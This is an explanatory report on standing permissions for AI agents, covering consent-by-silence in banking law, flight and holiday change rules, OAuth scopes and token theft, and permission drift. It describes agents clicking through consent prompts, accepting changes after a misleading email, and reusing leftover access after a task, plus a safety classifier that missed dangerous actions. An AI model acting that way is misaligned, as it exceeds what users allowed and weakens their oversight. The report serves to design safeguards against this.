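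An Austrian consumer association challenged such a clause in DenizBank's terms for contactless cards, and the Austrian courts asked whether silence could count as agreement to every conceivable change. In *DenizBank AG contre Verein für Konsumenteninformation* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the payments directive does not limit which terms a bank may change this way. That directive governs what the bank must tell the customer, but the clause must still be fair to consumers under the Unfair Terms Directive.

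The court did set one limit. Silence can cover only a "change", not a proposal that in reality amounts to a new contract. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had suggested a stricter test that would require explicit consent for everything except "non-essential changes", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The judges did not adopt it. They also left open what should happen when a change is so extensive that it amounts to a new contract, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

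Five months later, Germany's highest civil court applied the fairness test to Postbank and struck down both the general clause and a separate one for fees (Bundesgerichtshof, 2021). German contract law normally doesn't treat silence as acceptance, and Postbank's general clause reversed this for any change. The clause was unfair because it didn't define the possible changes, so the bank could use it to rewrite the whole contract or shift the balance between price and service in its own favour. The bank had argued that nobody could sensibly define the changes in advance.

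The court also noted that customers may stay silent because they agree, or because they are lethargic, uninterested, overwhelmed, unsure how to respond or ill. The clause treated silence as agreement whatever the reason, so the bank could effectively impose changes on inexperienced customers by proposing them. The court accepted that companies need a simple way to administer large numbers of contracts, but thought a narrower and more specific clause could meet that need, so a limited permission could still be valid.

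### After the German ruling

Between 2015 and 2020, German banks routinely raised account fees by treating customers' silence as acceptance, so customers did not have to approve the increases. A Bundestag paper cites a newspaper report that fees rose by 25% over that period. This doesn't show that the practice caused the rise, since low interest rates also gave banks a reason to charge more.

Bonheur and Kamprolf's *Bundesgerichtshof entscheidet über die Erstattung von Bankgebühren* describes a later case in which a customer asked a savings bank to refund fees it had introduced through such a clause. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled for the customer in November 2024, even though he had paid the fees for years before objecting.

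One cooperative bank instead wrote to customers who had not answered its request for consent and told them that their next transfer, cash withdrawal or card payment would count as agreement. A customer who needs to pay the rent can hardly avoid making a transfer. The Hanover regional court ruled against the bank in November 2022, according to PKF Fasselt's *Current accounts*.

Express consent has drawbacks too. The consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen warned that banks would ask customers to approve new terms, for instance with a click, and close the accounts of those who didn't. Customers who overlooked the letter could temporarily be left without an account. Bavaria's savings and cooperative banks have lobbied for easier changes to terms, arguing in *AGB-Anpassungen in Bankverträgen massengeschäftstauglich und kundengerecht gestalten* that the ruling has done lasting damage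 to the relationship between banks and customers. The banks have an obvious interest, but some customers do never reply, and an agent could largely solve that problem.

### Quiet changes and recent US rules

American regulators have paid particular attention to changes in how companies use customers' data. On 13 February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission published a warning to AI companies and others that wanted to train models on data they had already collected. The FTC wrote that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it adopted looser data practices and told consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The post creates no new rule, but the agency had brought such cases before. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) describes one from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning,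 which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The FTC charged the company with changing its privacy policy, without notice or consent, to share customers' data with third parties.

Whether a change is retroactive also matters for standing permissions. A customer can respond to a change that affects only future purchases by not buying anything more, but leaving doesn't undo a change that affects data the company already holds or a booking the traveller has already paid for.

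The FTC had less success with a general rule on "negative options", offers in which a seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its new rule, which covered consent and cancellation for subscriptions, because the agency had skipped a required economic analysis. Since July 2025, California has required companies with automatically renewing subscriptions to tell customers about a fee change between 7 and 30 days before it takes effect and to explain how to cancel, but a customer who does nothing still pays the new fee.

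### How few people read terms

All these notice rules depend on somebody reading the notice. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part. These data are better evidence than surveys in which people report their own reading habits, because they record what people actually did.

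In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch tested comprehension by asking 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About 74% chose a quick route that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that would take around half an hour to read properly. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of participants missed this.

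Both studies concern people signing up, and the second used only students, who may have trusted a site their university showed them. Neither measures how people respond when a company changes terms they have already accepted. Customers are probably no more likely to read those changes, since they already have the service and the notice arrives among other emails. But a short message about a single price rise is much less to read than a full contract, so the figures don't apply directly to every notice.

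### Changed flights

Travel law depends less on whether customers read notices, because it sorts changes by size. Under the Department of Transportation's refund rule of April 2024, which covers flights to, from or within the United States, a change is "significant" if a domestic flight leaves at least three hours early or arrives at least three hours late. For international flights, the threshold is six hours. A different departure or arrival airport, an additional connection or a move to a lower class of service also counts.

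A traveller who rejects a significant flight change can get the fare back, even on a non-refundable ticket. Airlines must refund credit card payments within seven business days and other payments within 20 calendar days. A traveller who accepts the new flight or a voucher gives up that refund.

The rule also lets an airline set a reasonable deadline for a traveller to respond to a change. A traveller who misses the deadline counts as having refused the change, so the airline can release the seat but owes a refund. If the airline sets no deadline, the traveller accepts the change by taking the flight and can claim a refund by not taking it.

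Congress wrote the three-hour and six-hour thresholds into law in May 2024, so the department cannot remove them by itself. In September 2025, the department announced plans for new rules on which cancellations entitle travellers to a refund. An agent should therefore check the current rule rather than rely on its training data.

The legal thresholds are much looser than the limits in the flight permission. If the traveller is due to arrive at 18:00 on a domestic flight, they are entitled to a refund only if the arrival moves to 21:00 or later. With a 90-minute cap, the agent would ask the traveller about any arrival after 19:30. If the new arrival time were 20:15, the traveller would have no right to a refund under this rule and could only ask for another flight under the airline's own policy. The agent should explain this when it asks, or the traveller may refuse the change expecting a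 refund.

A traveller who lets an agent accept delays of up to four hours on a domestic flight also lets it give up their right to a refund when the delay exceeds the legal threshold. The agent could warn them about this when they set the limit, before any airline has proposed a delay.

The thresholds count from the original schedule. An airline that delays a domestic flight by an hour three times has therefore made a significant change, even if each notice described a minor one. An agent that keeps only the latest version of a booking could miss the refund.

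### Changed package holidays

The EU's Package Travel Directive of 2015 covers holidays that combine, for example, a flight and a hotel. An organiser may make an insignificant change without the traveller's agreement if the contract reserves that right and the organiser clearly informs the traveller. It may raise the price only for specified reasons, such as fuel costs, taxes or exchange rates, and must notify the traveller at least 20 days before the trip.

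If the organiser has to alter a main feature of the holiday significantly, or wants to raise the price by more than 8%, the traveller can accept the change or end the contract without a fee, within a reasonable period that the organiser sets. If the organiser offers a substitute holiday of lower quality, the traveller is due a price reduction. Travellers who end the contract must get their money back within 14 days.

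National law decides what happens if the traveller doesn't answer, though the directive requires the organiser to explain the consequences. In Germany, a traveller who hasn't answered by the deadline has accepted the change. The UK, which wrote the directive into its own law before leaving the EU, requires the organiser to ask a second time. If there is still no answer, the organiser may cancel the holiday and refund the traveller.

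| Arrangement | Changes that give the traveller a choice | If the traveller does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| US flight | Three hours on a domestic route, six on an international one, or a new airport, extra connection or lower class | Missing the airline's deadline counts as refusal, and the airline owes a refund |
| Package holiday under German law | A significant change to a main feature, or a price rise above 8% | The traveller has accepted |
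| Package holiday under UK law | The same | The organiser asks again, then may cancel and refund |

The same overlooked email could therefore leave a German customer with a different hotel and a British customer with no holiday. Acceptance by silence protects people who want to travel in any case, as someone with non-refundable concert tickets in the destination city probably would. Cancellation protects those who cared about the feature that changed.

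If an agent is told to "ask the traveller and wait", waiting for the traveller's answer can therefore decide the outcome. The agent has to find out what happens if the traveller doesn't reply, and include that and the deadline in its question. The permission could also specify a reply for when the traveller can't be reached, such as "accept a hotel change but refuse a change of dates". Without one, the outcome depends on which country's law applies.

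EU negotiators provisionally agreed on revisions to the directive in December 2025, with much of the attention on vouchers and refunds. Member states must write a revised directive into national law before it binds organisers, so an agent may need to apply different versions to bookings made at different times.

### An agent that reads every notice

Agents could make notice of contract changes work as lawmakers intended. In a footnote to *Douglas*, the Ninth Circuit observed that without notice a customer would have to check the contract every day and compare every word with the old version. The court's point was that customers shouldn't have to do this, but software can do it in seconds. An agent could store each version of a contract, find the sentences that changed and explain how they would affect the customer. It could also object within the two months that European payment law allows,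 which few customers manage to do.

If enough agents objected, companies might propose fewer unfavourable changes. A bank that expects almost all its customers to stay silent loses little by proposing a higher fee, but it would have to be more careful if a tenth of them refused on the first day. This is a prediction, since nobody has yet measured how companies behave when most of their customers have such agents.

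The opposing argument starts with receipt. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic message can count as received even if no individual knows it has arrived. It only has to reach a system the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process. A mailbox that an agent monitors would often qualify. Receipt is not agreement, but it removes the customer's simplest defence, that the notice never came.

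In *Badie*, the California Court of Appeal also explained that people can be bound by their agent's consent to a term even when they don't know about it. The trial court had relied on an earlier case, *Madden*, when it ruled for the bank. In *Madden*, a California state employee had to arbitrate a claim against her health plan although she had never heard of the arbitration clause, because a state board with legal authority to negotiate for employees had agreed to it. *Madden* did not apply to Bank of America's customers because nobody had negotiated the card agreements on their behalf.

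A court could not simply apply the same rule to an AI agent, which is neither a state board nor a legal person. But a company could argue that a user who authorizes software to read and answer contract notices should bear the consequences, and point to a log showing that the agent read the notice and did nothing. Silence looks much more like agreement when it follows a careful reading than when nobody opened the email.

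The same argument could be used against part of the German ruling. The Bundesgerichtshof worried about customers who stay silent because they are ill or overwhelmed, and an agent is neither, so a bank might claim that customers with agents no longer need the protection. The rest of the reasoning would still apply. Postbank's clause was unfair partly because it covered every possible change, and it is just as broad for a customer who can read quickly. A court could also reasonably refuse to give people with agents weaker rights than people without them.

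According to Counsel's *BAWAG PSK Bank für Arbeit und Wirtschaft und Österreichische Postsparkasse AG*, changes that a bank puts in an online-banking mailbox may not count as properly provided under European law unless the customer can store the information and the bank actively draws the customer's attention to it. The court had human customers in mind. If an agent files the alert without mentioning it, the customer doesn't learn of the changes, even though the bank has done its part.

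### Acceptance by an agent that is doing something else

An agent can also accept new terms without deciding to. Suppose a bank tells its customers on Monday that further use of the account will count as accepting new terms, and on Tuesday the agent makes a transfer the customer scheduled months ago. The Hanover court rejected this kind of clause for a German bank, but in the United States continued use after proper notice may be enough. The agent should therefore check for pending changes to the terms before it uses a service, just as it rereads a booking before accepting a new flight time.

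Requiring a click protects people because someone who does nothing keeps the old terms, so the company has to persuade them to act. An agent that clicks through pop-ups to finish a task removes that protection. The bank would then have time-stamped, express consent from a customer who never saw the question, which would be better evidence for the bank than the silence the German court refused to accept.

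Users can avoid much of this by deciding in advance what the agent may do with notices. A cautious permission would let the agent receive and compare new terms, but accept them only if they clearly favour the user, such as a lower fee with no other changes. If the company treats silence as agreement, the agent should object before the deadline unless the user has approved the change. It must first check what would happen if it objected, because a user may prefer to pay a slightly higher fee than lose an essential bank account.

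The agent should also record receipt, reading and acceptance separately. A UCP acknowledgement already shows only that a notice arrived. The agent could answer other notices with a standard reply: "Received for review. This message does not accept any change." This would make it harder for a company to present an automatic acknowledgement as consent, but it would not override a valid clause in the existing contract or stop the company from treating continued use as agreement.

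### Terms that the user offers

IEEE 7012, a technical standard from January 2026 known as MyTerms, lets individuals offer their own privacy terms to websites, apps and AI agents, rather than the usual other way round. According to the engineering association IEEE, the individual acts as the first party and chooses a standard agreement from a list that an independent, non-commercial body maintains. Software on each side can handle the exchange, and both sides keep a record of what they agreed. IEEE compares this to artists' use of Creative Commons licences, which offer a few ready-made terms that anyone can recognise.

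Supporters of MyTerms see it as a replacement for cookie banners and privacy policies. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* says such policies can be changed, are not binding and are too long for most people to read, and it promises "full personal agency" through contracts. Customer Commons, the organisation that coined the name MyTerms, hopes to create a part of the internet without surveillance. InfoQ's *MyTerms* (2026) reports that the standard also specifies how individuals can enforce their requirements.

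These are the hopes of the standard's promoters. A contract needs two parties, and a website that earns money from tracking has little reason to sign one that forbids it. Creative Commons licences worked because the artist owned something other people wanted to use. An individual visitor usually has less to bargain with, unless many visitors offer the same terms or a law requires companies to answer them.

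For standing permissions, the method could be more useful than the privacy terms. A neutral body could publish a short agreement for flight changes, with blanks for the largest delay, the total delay and the number of changes. The traveller's agent would offer it before paying, and the airline would accept or refuse. Both sides would then hold the same text, so the airline could not later argue that its own terms gave "minor schedule change" a wider meaning.

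Airlines might be more willing to accept such an agreement than websites are to accept limits on tracking, because airlines would get fast answers to small changes in return. The agreement could also include a term that silence never counts as acceptance, though an airline would probably insist on an exception for flights it can no longer operate. IEEE 7012 covers only privacy, so someone would have to write these terms and find a body to maintain them. If airlines wrote the standard versions, travellers would again be choosing among terms that the other side had drafted.

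## Scopes and tokens in OAuth

A standard agreement on flight changes would help only if software could apply it to a traveller's account. OAuth already lets software access a user's account within set limits, and developers have had more than a decade to learn how well those limits work.

### One grant from start to finish

Suppose a traveller wants a travel app to manage their bookings with an airline. If the airline followed UCP's *Identity Linking Capability*, which sets out how businesses should use OAuth with agents, the grant would take five steps:

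1. The app opens the airline's own sign-in page and passes on a list of the scopes it wants.
2. The traveller signs in and sees a consent screen, which might read "Allow this app to manage your bookings".
3. If the traveller agrees, the airline gives the app a one-time code.
4. The app exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.
5. The app presents the access token with each request, and the airline checks that the token covers that request.

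With OAuth, the app never receives the traveller's password. An agent that signs in with a stored password, as OpenAI's dots now can, is not limited by a scope, so it can do almost anything the traveller could.

The access token often expires within about an hour, but the app can use the refresh token to get another without asking the traveller, so the permission can last as long as the refresh token does. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and that a few never end it. An app that checks for delays every morning would therefore keep its access indefinitely, just as an insurer keeps a SEPA mandate valid by collecting one premium a year.

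### What a scope leaves open

UCP defines its scope for changing orders, order:manage, as covering "cancellation, returns, and other modifications", with no limit on price, size or number of changes. An agent that needs it to exchange a pair of shoes for another size would also have permission to cancel a $900 order. The order specification defines only one operation, reading an order, so each business largely decides what else "manage" allows.

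A business can define narrower scopes. An airline, for example, could separate rescheduling from cancelling, but if travellers could choose how many minutes a flight may be moved, it would need a new scope for every number they might choose. A business can also attach conditions to a scope, such as a recent sign-in or a second authentication factor. These conditions help confirm that the right person is behind a request, but they don't limit how much the request may change.

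Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, suggests eight scopes for shopping agents and gives each a risk level. It rates browsing as low risk, and completing a purchase or starting a return as high risk. Separate scopes let a customer allow returns without allowing purchases, but none of the eight has a field for an amount or a count.

Finer scopes also make consent screens longer. In January 2026, UCP's *Identity Linking* told platforms to request every scope they might need, even ones the business didn't support, and to hide the detail behind one general line. The August version lets a platform request only the scopes it intends to use, but still recommends grouping them on the screen. Google's *Identity Linking* likewise asks merchants for one bundled screen "rather than granular technical toggles".

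This advice makes sense because people may stop reading a long list of switches. But a traveller can't allow rescheduling and forbid cancellation if the screen bundles the two permissions.

### When the institution makes the change

OAuth usually lets the user's software act at an institution, whereas a standing permission lets the institution change something the user has arranged. An airline's system can refuse an app's request to move a flight if the request has no valid token. But the airline controls its own booking records, so it can change them without a token from anyone, as a shop does with an order before it sends a UCP order notice.

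A developer could try to swap the roles by having the traveller's agent issue a token to the airline, which would attach it to each proposal. The agent could then confirm that the traveller had allowed the airline to propose that kind of change. It could reject a proposal without a valid token, but the traveller would need a contract or the law to stop the airline from moving the flight anyway.

Much of what people have learned from OAuth still applies, because it concerns how companies ask for permission and what happens to a permission afterwards. An app developer may ask for access to a whole mailbox to find one kind of email, just as an airline may ask to change "schedule and service" when it needs to change only arrival times. In both cases, the broader request means the company doesn't have to ask again.

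### Apps that ask for more than they need

Li, Tian and Jin examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and compared the access each app requested with what its description suggested it needed. They judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than they needed. Often the developer had no narrower option. For example, an Uber feature that finds itineraries in flight confirmation emails has to request access to all the user's messages, because Gmail offers no scope for travel emails alone.

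The 81% figure depends on the researchers' reading of the apps' descriptions, since they could not see the source code. Two of them labelled the apps independently and settled disagreements by discussion. This makes careless judgments less likely, but the researchers could still have missed functions that the descriptions leave out.

In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) studied apps for Microsoft 365, which many companies and universities use. They found more than 8,000 apps but could obtain both a usable description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. For Wikipedia's app, only one of the three installation routes they compared gave the user any information about permissions.

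They then grouped the 1,069 apps into 24 topics and used three statistical methods to find apps whose permissions differed from those of others in the same topic. All three methods flagged 139 apps, or 13%. Some flagged apps had good reasons for unusual permissions and others had fewer permissions than they seemed to need, so the 13% doesn't measure misuse. The methods could also miss excessive permissions that are common within a topic. If every calendar app asks for too much, none of them looks unusual, so the 13% doesn't contradict the 81% in the Google study.

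Permissions also varied widely among apps that do similar work. Almost 40% of the AI translation apps asked for a single permission, while similar apps asked for between 10 and 20. A traveller's agent could compare airlines in the same way. If most airlines ask only to change times and one also asks to change the fare type, the agent could point this out before the traveller agrees.

In mid-2025, Microsoft changed its recommended settings so that an administrator must approve third-party apps before staff can use them. Private travellers have no administrator, so their agent would have to check the apps.

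### What people understand on consent screens

Li, Tian and Jin also surveyed 100 people in the United States about Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. For each app, participants saw either the usual broad access request or a narrower one, such as a request for only the calendar events that contain Zoom links. Between 91% and 97% understood that the broad requests gave full access to the data, and more than 40% said they would probably refuse.

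The narrower requests reduced the share of people likely to refuse by 72% for Zoom (from 42.5% to 12.0%), 56% for Uber and 78% for Notability. One participant objected to letting Uber read every email but would have shared a separate folder of travel messages.

These results look much better than those from the fictitious social network, where almost everyone missed the first-born clause, probably in large part because people paid more attention. The consent screens were short, and the survey asked people what the access meant before asking whether they would grant it. People in a hurry to book a flight would probably understand less, and what people say they would refuse may differ from what they actually refuse.

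The preference for narrow requests is easier to believe because people in the Conleash study also granted reusable permissions more often when they could choose a narrow one. This preference gives airlines a commercial reason to ask for narrower permissions, since more travellers might agree.

A user may understand a grant when it begins but have forgotten it a year later. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021) recommends that providers automatically review and withdraw access, both for whole apps and for individual permissions.

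### Asking only when access is needed

One remedy is for an app to request few permissions at the start and more as it needs them. Under UCP's identity-linking rules, when an app tries an operation its token doesn't cover, the business replies with the scopes that operation requires. The app then asks the user only for the missing ones. A travel app could start with permission to read a user's bookings, and request permission to change them only when it first needed to.

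This works well when the user is present. Li, Tian and Jin found that 7 of their 62 apps needed data only during installation, 36 needed it when the user did something, and 19 needed it on a schedule. In a larger set of 218, only six needed access at unpredictable times, because another person's action could trigger it. In their example, a colleague submits new code while the account holder is offline, and the software has to test it immediately.

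A standing permission belongs with those six. The airline decides when to move the flight, and the traveller may be asleep when it does. The traveller therefore can't rely on a setting such as "allow only while using the app", and has to limit what the agent may change instead of when it may act.

OAuthHub, a research system, downloads a user's data to their phone or computer, filters it there and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. It could give a travel app the user's flight emails without the rest of the mailbox, but it works only while the device is on.

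### The flight limits as a Rich Authorization Request

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let an app describe in detail what it wants permission to do. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, give the example of transferring 45 euros to one merchant, which is too specific for an ordinary scope. The limits on the flight due to arrive at 18:00 could look like this, with invented names for the type and most of the fields:

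```json
[
  {
    "type": "https://airline.example/accept_change",
    "actions": ["accept"],
    "identifier": "booking-7KQ2M4",
    "original_arrival": "2027-03-12T18:00:00+01:00",
    "max_single_change_minutes": 60,
    "max_total_change_minutes": 90,
    "max_changes": 2,
    "max_fare": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "210.00"},
    "protected": ["stops", "checked_bag", "refund"],
    "expires": "2027-03-11T23:59:59+01:00"
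  }
]
```

The agent would send this request to the airline, whose server would show the traveller the details and attach the approved version to the token. The server may grant something different from what the agent requested, so the consent screen could let the traveller pick the booking or lower a limit. If the agent later tried to accept an arrival at 19:40, 100 minutes late, the airline's system should refuse.

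Under RFC 9396, a server must reject a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. AP2 has a similar rule for unknown constraints.

To enforce the request's maximum of two changes, the airline has to count them, and it should keep that count with the traveller's original grant. If it kept a separate count for each access token, the agent could accept two changes, refresh the token an hour later and accept two more.

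OAuth also has no standard way to tell which of two detailed requests is narrower, so each airline would have to write its own comparison rules unless the industry agreed on a shared type.

As with the change mandate sketched for AP2, the airline would be checking acceptances that it wants to receive, so the agent should run its own test first. The request would also state the traveller's limits, so the airline wouldn't have to probe for them.

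### The Salesloft Drift incident

Narrow permissions also limit the harm when someone steals a token. Drift, a chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft, connects to systems where companies keep customer records, including Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens, rather than a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between about 8 and 18 August 2025.

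In The Record's *Salesloft*, Larsen said that Google knew of at least 700 victims. They included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, so security expertise was not enough to protect a customer whose supplier held the tokens. Much of the stolen data came from customer support records, some of which contained passwords or other credentials.

The attacker also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce.

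A company that provides agents to consumers could hold tokens for millions of people at thousands of institutions, making it an even more attractive target for thieves. The damage from a theft would depend heavily on what each token allowed. A thief with an order:manage token could cancel orders, while a thief with a token for the flight permission above could only accept changes that the airline had already proposed and that stayed within the traveller's limits.

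### Making stolen tokens less useful

*RFC 9700*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, sets out current OAuth security guidance from the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth and many other internet standards. It recommends giving each access token only the privileges it needs and restricting it to one server or a small group of servers. A token for an airline's booking system should then not work on a hotel's system.

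It also recommends sender-bound tokens, which work only for software that can prove it holds a particular cryptographic key. A thief who copies the token but not the key can't use it. The protection fails if the thief has taken over the software that holds both. Keeping the key in a separate security module helps, because the thief can then use the token only while the module is available.

Refresh tokens need care because they carry the full access the user granted. For apps that can't keep a credential secret, such as phone apps, the server must either bind the refresh token to the app or replace it at every use. If someone steals a token under the replacement method, the thief and the real app will eventually both try to use it, and one of them will present it after it has been replaced. The server can't determine which one is the thief, so it cancels the current token and the user has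 to grant access again.

RFC 9700 also recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but it lets each provider decide how long that period is. This ends access for apps that are no longer used, but not for an agent that monitors a booking every day. When the permission covers a flight, the airline should set the refresh token to expire at the end of the day before departure, even if the agent is still using it.

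None of these measures helps when the real agent uses a valid token for the wrong purpose. A misleading email from an airline could lead the agent to accept a change, and the token would pass every check. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide whether to authorise each of an agent's actions, instead of treating a broad credential from the start of the task as approval for everything that follows. They name enforcing this and limiting accumulated actions as the two main unsolved problems.

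### Proposals for agents at the IETF and the OpenID Foundation

*On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, an individual IETF draft from May 2025, addresses part of this problem. It would have the user consent to a particular agent and would record both the user and the agent in the access token. An airline could then tell from its log whether the traveller or the agent accepted a change. Anyone can submit an individual draft, so it doesn't carry the IETF's endorsement.

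The OpenID Foundation, which maintains the sign-in standard built on OAuth, argued in its October 2025 white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that agents should act under explicit delegated authority instead of impersonating their users. The Foundation considered existing standards adequate for simple cases within one organisation, but not for agents that work across many organisations or pass tasks to other agents. A traveller's agent that deals with airlines, hotels and shops falls into the second group.

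Another IETF group is working on Web Bot Auth, which uses cryptography so that a website can verify which agent is visiting. Mastercard lists it among the standards that merchants should follow. It would help an airline recognise a genuine agent, but it doesn't show what the traveller has allowed the agent to do.

UCP builds on a separate IETF draft, on identity chaining. If a user has already linked an agent to a trusted identity provider, the agent can connect to a new business without sending the user through another sign-in page. The provider issues a single-use credential for that business, which should expire within 60 seconds, and the business exchanges it for its own access token. UCP advises businesses not to add a refresh token, because it could keep working after the user ended the link with the identity provider. The user may never see the new business's consent screen, though,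 so a broad scope would be even easier to miss.

Rich Authorization Requests give an app no standard way to discover which fields a server accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an individual draft, would let an airline publish a machine-readable description of its format. If a request lacked the necessary permission, the airline could reply with the details the agent needed to ask for. This would help an agent that deals with dozens of airlines, but the description wouldn't show which of two permissions is narrower.

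The IETF's OAuth working group is also revising its security guidance. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) covers threats that researchers have discovered since RFC 9700 appeared in January 2025.

For changes outside the limits, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an older OpenID standard, may be more useful than any of these drafts. It lets software ask for a user's approval through another device, and RFC 9396 allows the request to carry detailed terms. If the airline proposed an arrival at 19:40, the agent could ask the airline's server for permission to accept that one change, and the server would send the question to the traveller's phone. The airline would control the wording, so the agent should also send the traveller its own comparison of the old and new bookings.

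## How a permission comes to cover more than the user meant

A question on the traveller's phone helps only when a change breaks a limit. Even when every change stays within the limits, a permission can come to allow more in practice without fresh consent from the user. This is called drift. It can happen when small changes add up, the user's circumstances change, the permission passes to a new holder, a category named in the permission takes on a new meaning, or the user stops paying attention.

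### Small changes that add up

Suppose a traveller permits an airline to delay a flight by up to 60 minutes at a time but sets no cap on the total delay. The airline delays the flight five times, by 45 minutes each. The permission covers each delay, and the flight arrives 225 minutes late.

Bills can rise gradually in the same way. Suppose a customer lets a phone company raise a $40 monthly bill by up to $5 at a time, measured from the last payment. After twelve $5 increases, the bill is $100. Regulation E has the same weakness when it lets customers choose to be notified only if a payment differs greatly from the previous one. A percentage limit can be worse, because the allowed increase grows with the bill.

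| Limit on a rise | Highest possible bill after twelve rises |
|---|---|
| $5 above the latest bill | $100.00 |
| 10% above the latest bill | $125.54 |
| $5 above the original bill | $45.00 |
| 10% above the original bill | $44.00 |

Measuring from the original state stops the drift in both examples. The second 45-minute delay would make the flight 90 minutes late, so the agent would ask the traveller. The phone bill could reach $45 but not $50.

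Measuring rises against the original price is less convenient for arrangements that last for years. After a decade of inflation, a customer may consider $55 reasonable, but the agent would still ask about any rise that takes the price above $45. The customer can then approve a new baseline. The agent shouldn't reset the baseline automatically, even once a year, because annual rises of $5 would still eventually take the bill from $40 to $100 without the agent asking the customer.

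Separate baselines also miss growth across several arrangements. If a household has ten subscriptions and lets each rise by $5, it can end up paying $50 more a month without being asked to approve it. A combined cap would catch this if the agent keeps a running total.

An agent might also treat a single approval as a precedent, even though a traveller who agrees once to a 100-minute delay has not raised the 90-minute cap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar error in a classifier that decides which actions the company's programming agent may take without asking. The classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because the user had approved a similar action earlier. A user's answer to a referral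 should therefore apply only to that change.

### A reason that no longer holds

In March, a traveller books a trip to Lisbon and lets the airline move the outbound flight to any time on Friday or Saturday, because the date doesn't matter. In April, a friend in Lisbon chooses that Saturday for a wedding. The traveller's reason for giving the permission no longer holds, but its wording hasn't changed. In May, the airline moves the flight to Saturday evening, the agent accepts, and the traveller misses the ceremony.

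*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in programming agents, which often keep access to a file after finishing the work that required it. The paper presents Portico, a system that withdraws such access. In one example, an agent starts with access to one source file and its tests. When it requests a second file, Portico grants access because the written task description lists that file as available on request. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the access and rejects any later attempt to use it. The agent's own claims about whether the work is finished have no effect, because Portico relies only on trusted events such as a test result or a person's decision.

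Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same access at the same moments but never withdrew it. Both completed the same tasks and made identical decisions until Portico withdrew access. After that, Portico blocked all ten attempts to reuse old access, and the other version allowed them all. This small test shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often agents misuse leftover access in ordinary work. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that approvals kept from earlier tasks made agents easier to misuse.

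The traveller has to state the condition for the permission, because no test result will show that a weekend is no longer flexible. The permission could read "any time on Friday or Saturday, as long as I have no other plans". An agent with access to the traveller's calendar would suspend the permission when the wedding appeared there. It could act on quite weak evidence, since after a mistaken suspension it would only have to ask the traveller one extra question. Someone who planted a false event in the calendar could make the agent ask more questions but couldn't make it accept more changes.

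If the traveller never enters the wedding in the calendar, the agent can't take it into account. So a traveller who books months ahead should be wary of wide limits, even if the date doesn't seem to matter much at the time.

### A new holder

The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that put unused browser tabs to sleep, had about two million users when its developer sold it to an undisclosed buyer in 2020. The buyer did not need the users' agreement, and the extension kept the access to web pages that users had granted when the original developer owned it. In February 2021, Google removed the extension from Chrome because it contained malware.

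Joe Douglas's telephone contract passed from AOL to Talk America, and his automatic payments continued after the takeover. Standing permissions for bookings could pass to a new company just as quietly. If a hotel chain buys a small tour operator, it may also acquire thousands of permissions from customers who trusted the old owner.

Checking signatures doesn't solve this, because the buyer of a company normally gets its cryptographic keys. The permission should instead name the institution's owner and require the institution to announce a change of control. The agent would then suspend the permission until the user confirmed the new owner. If a company concealed a sale, the agent might not notice, but the user could later argue that the permission had already ended.

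The agent can change too, for example when its provider replaces the underlying model. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask which changes a user's grant of authority should survive. They propose setting, at the start, a limit on everything the agent may do under the grant and a list of the kinds of change it survives. After any other kind of change, a separate monitoring program suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be harmless.

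The agent can have less authority than the ceiling allows. Its active authority can shrink freely but can grow only on evidence specified in advance. If B is the ceiling and P′ is the authority proposed at some moment, the agent receives P = P′ ∩ B, the part of the proposal within the ceiling. Only a new grant from the user can change B.

Zhang and Zhang identify six overlapping kinds of change that can make a permission out of date. The examples below apply them to a booking agent.

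| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Control state | The provider replaces the model or edits its instructions |
| Capability | The agent gains access to the traveller's bank account |
| Delegation | The agent hands the airline's messages to a second agent |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from comparing flights to cancelling one |
| Trust context | The agent saves a sentence from an airline's email as a rule for later |
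| Enforcement | The provider weakens the program that checks the limits |

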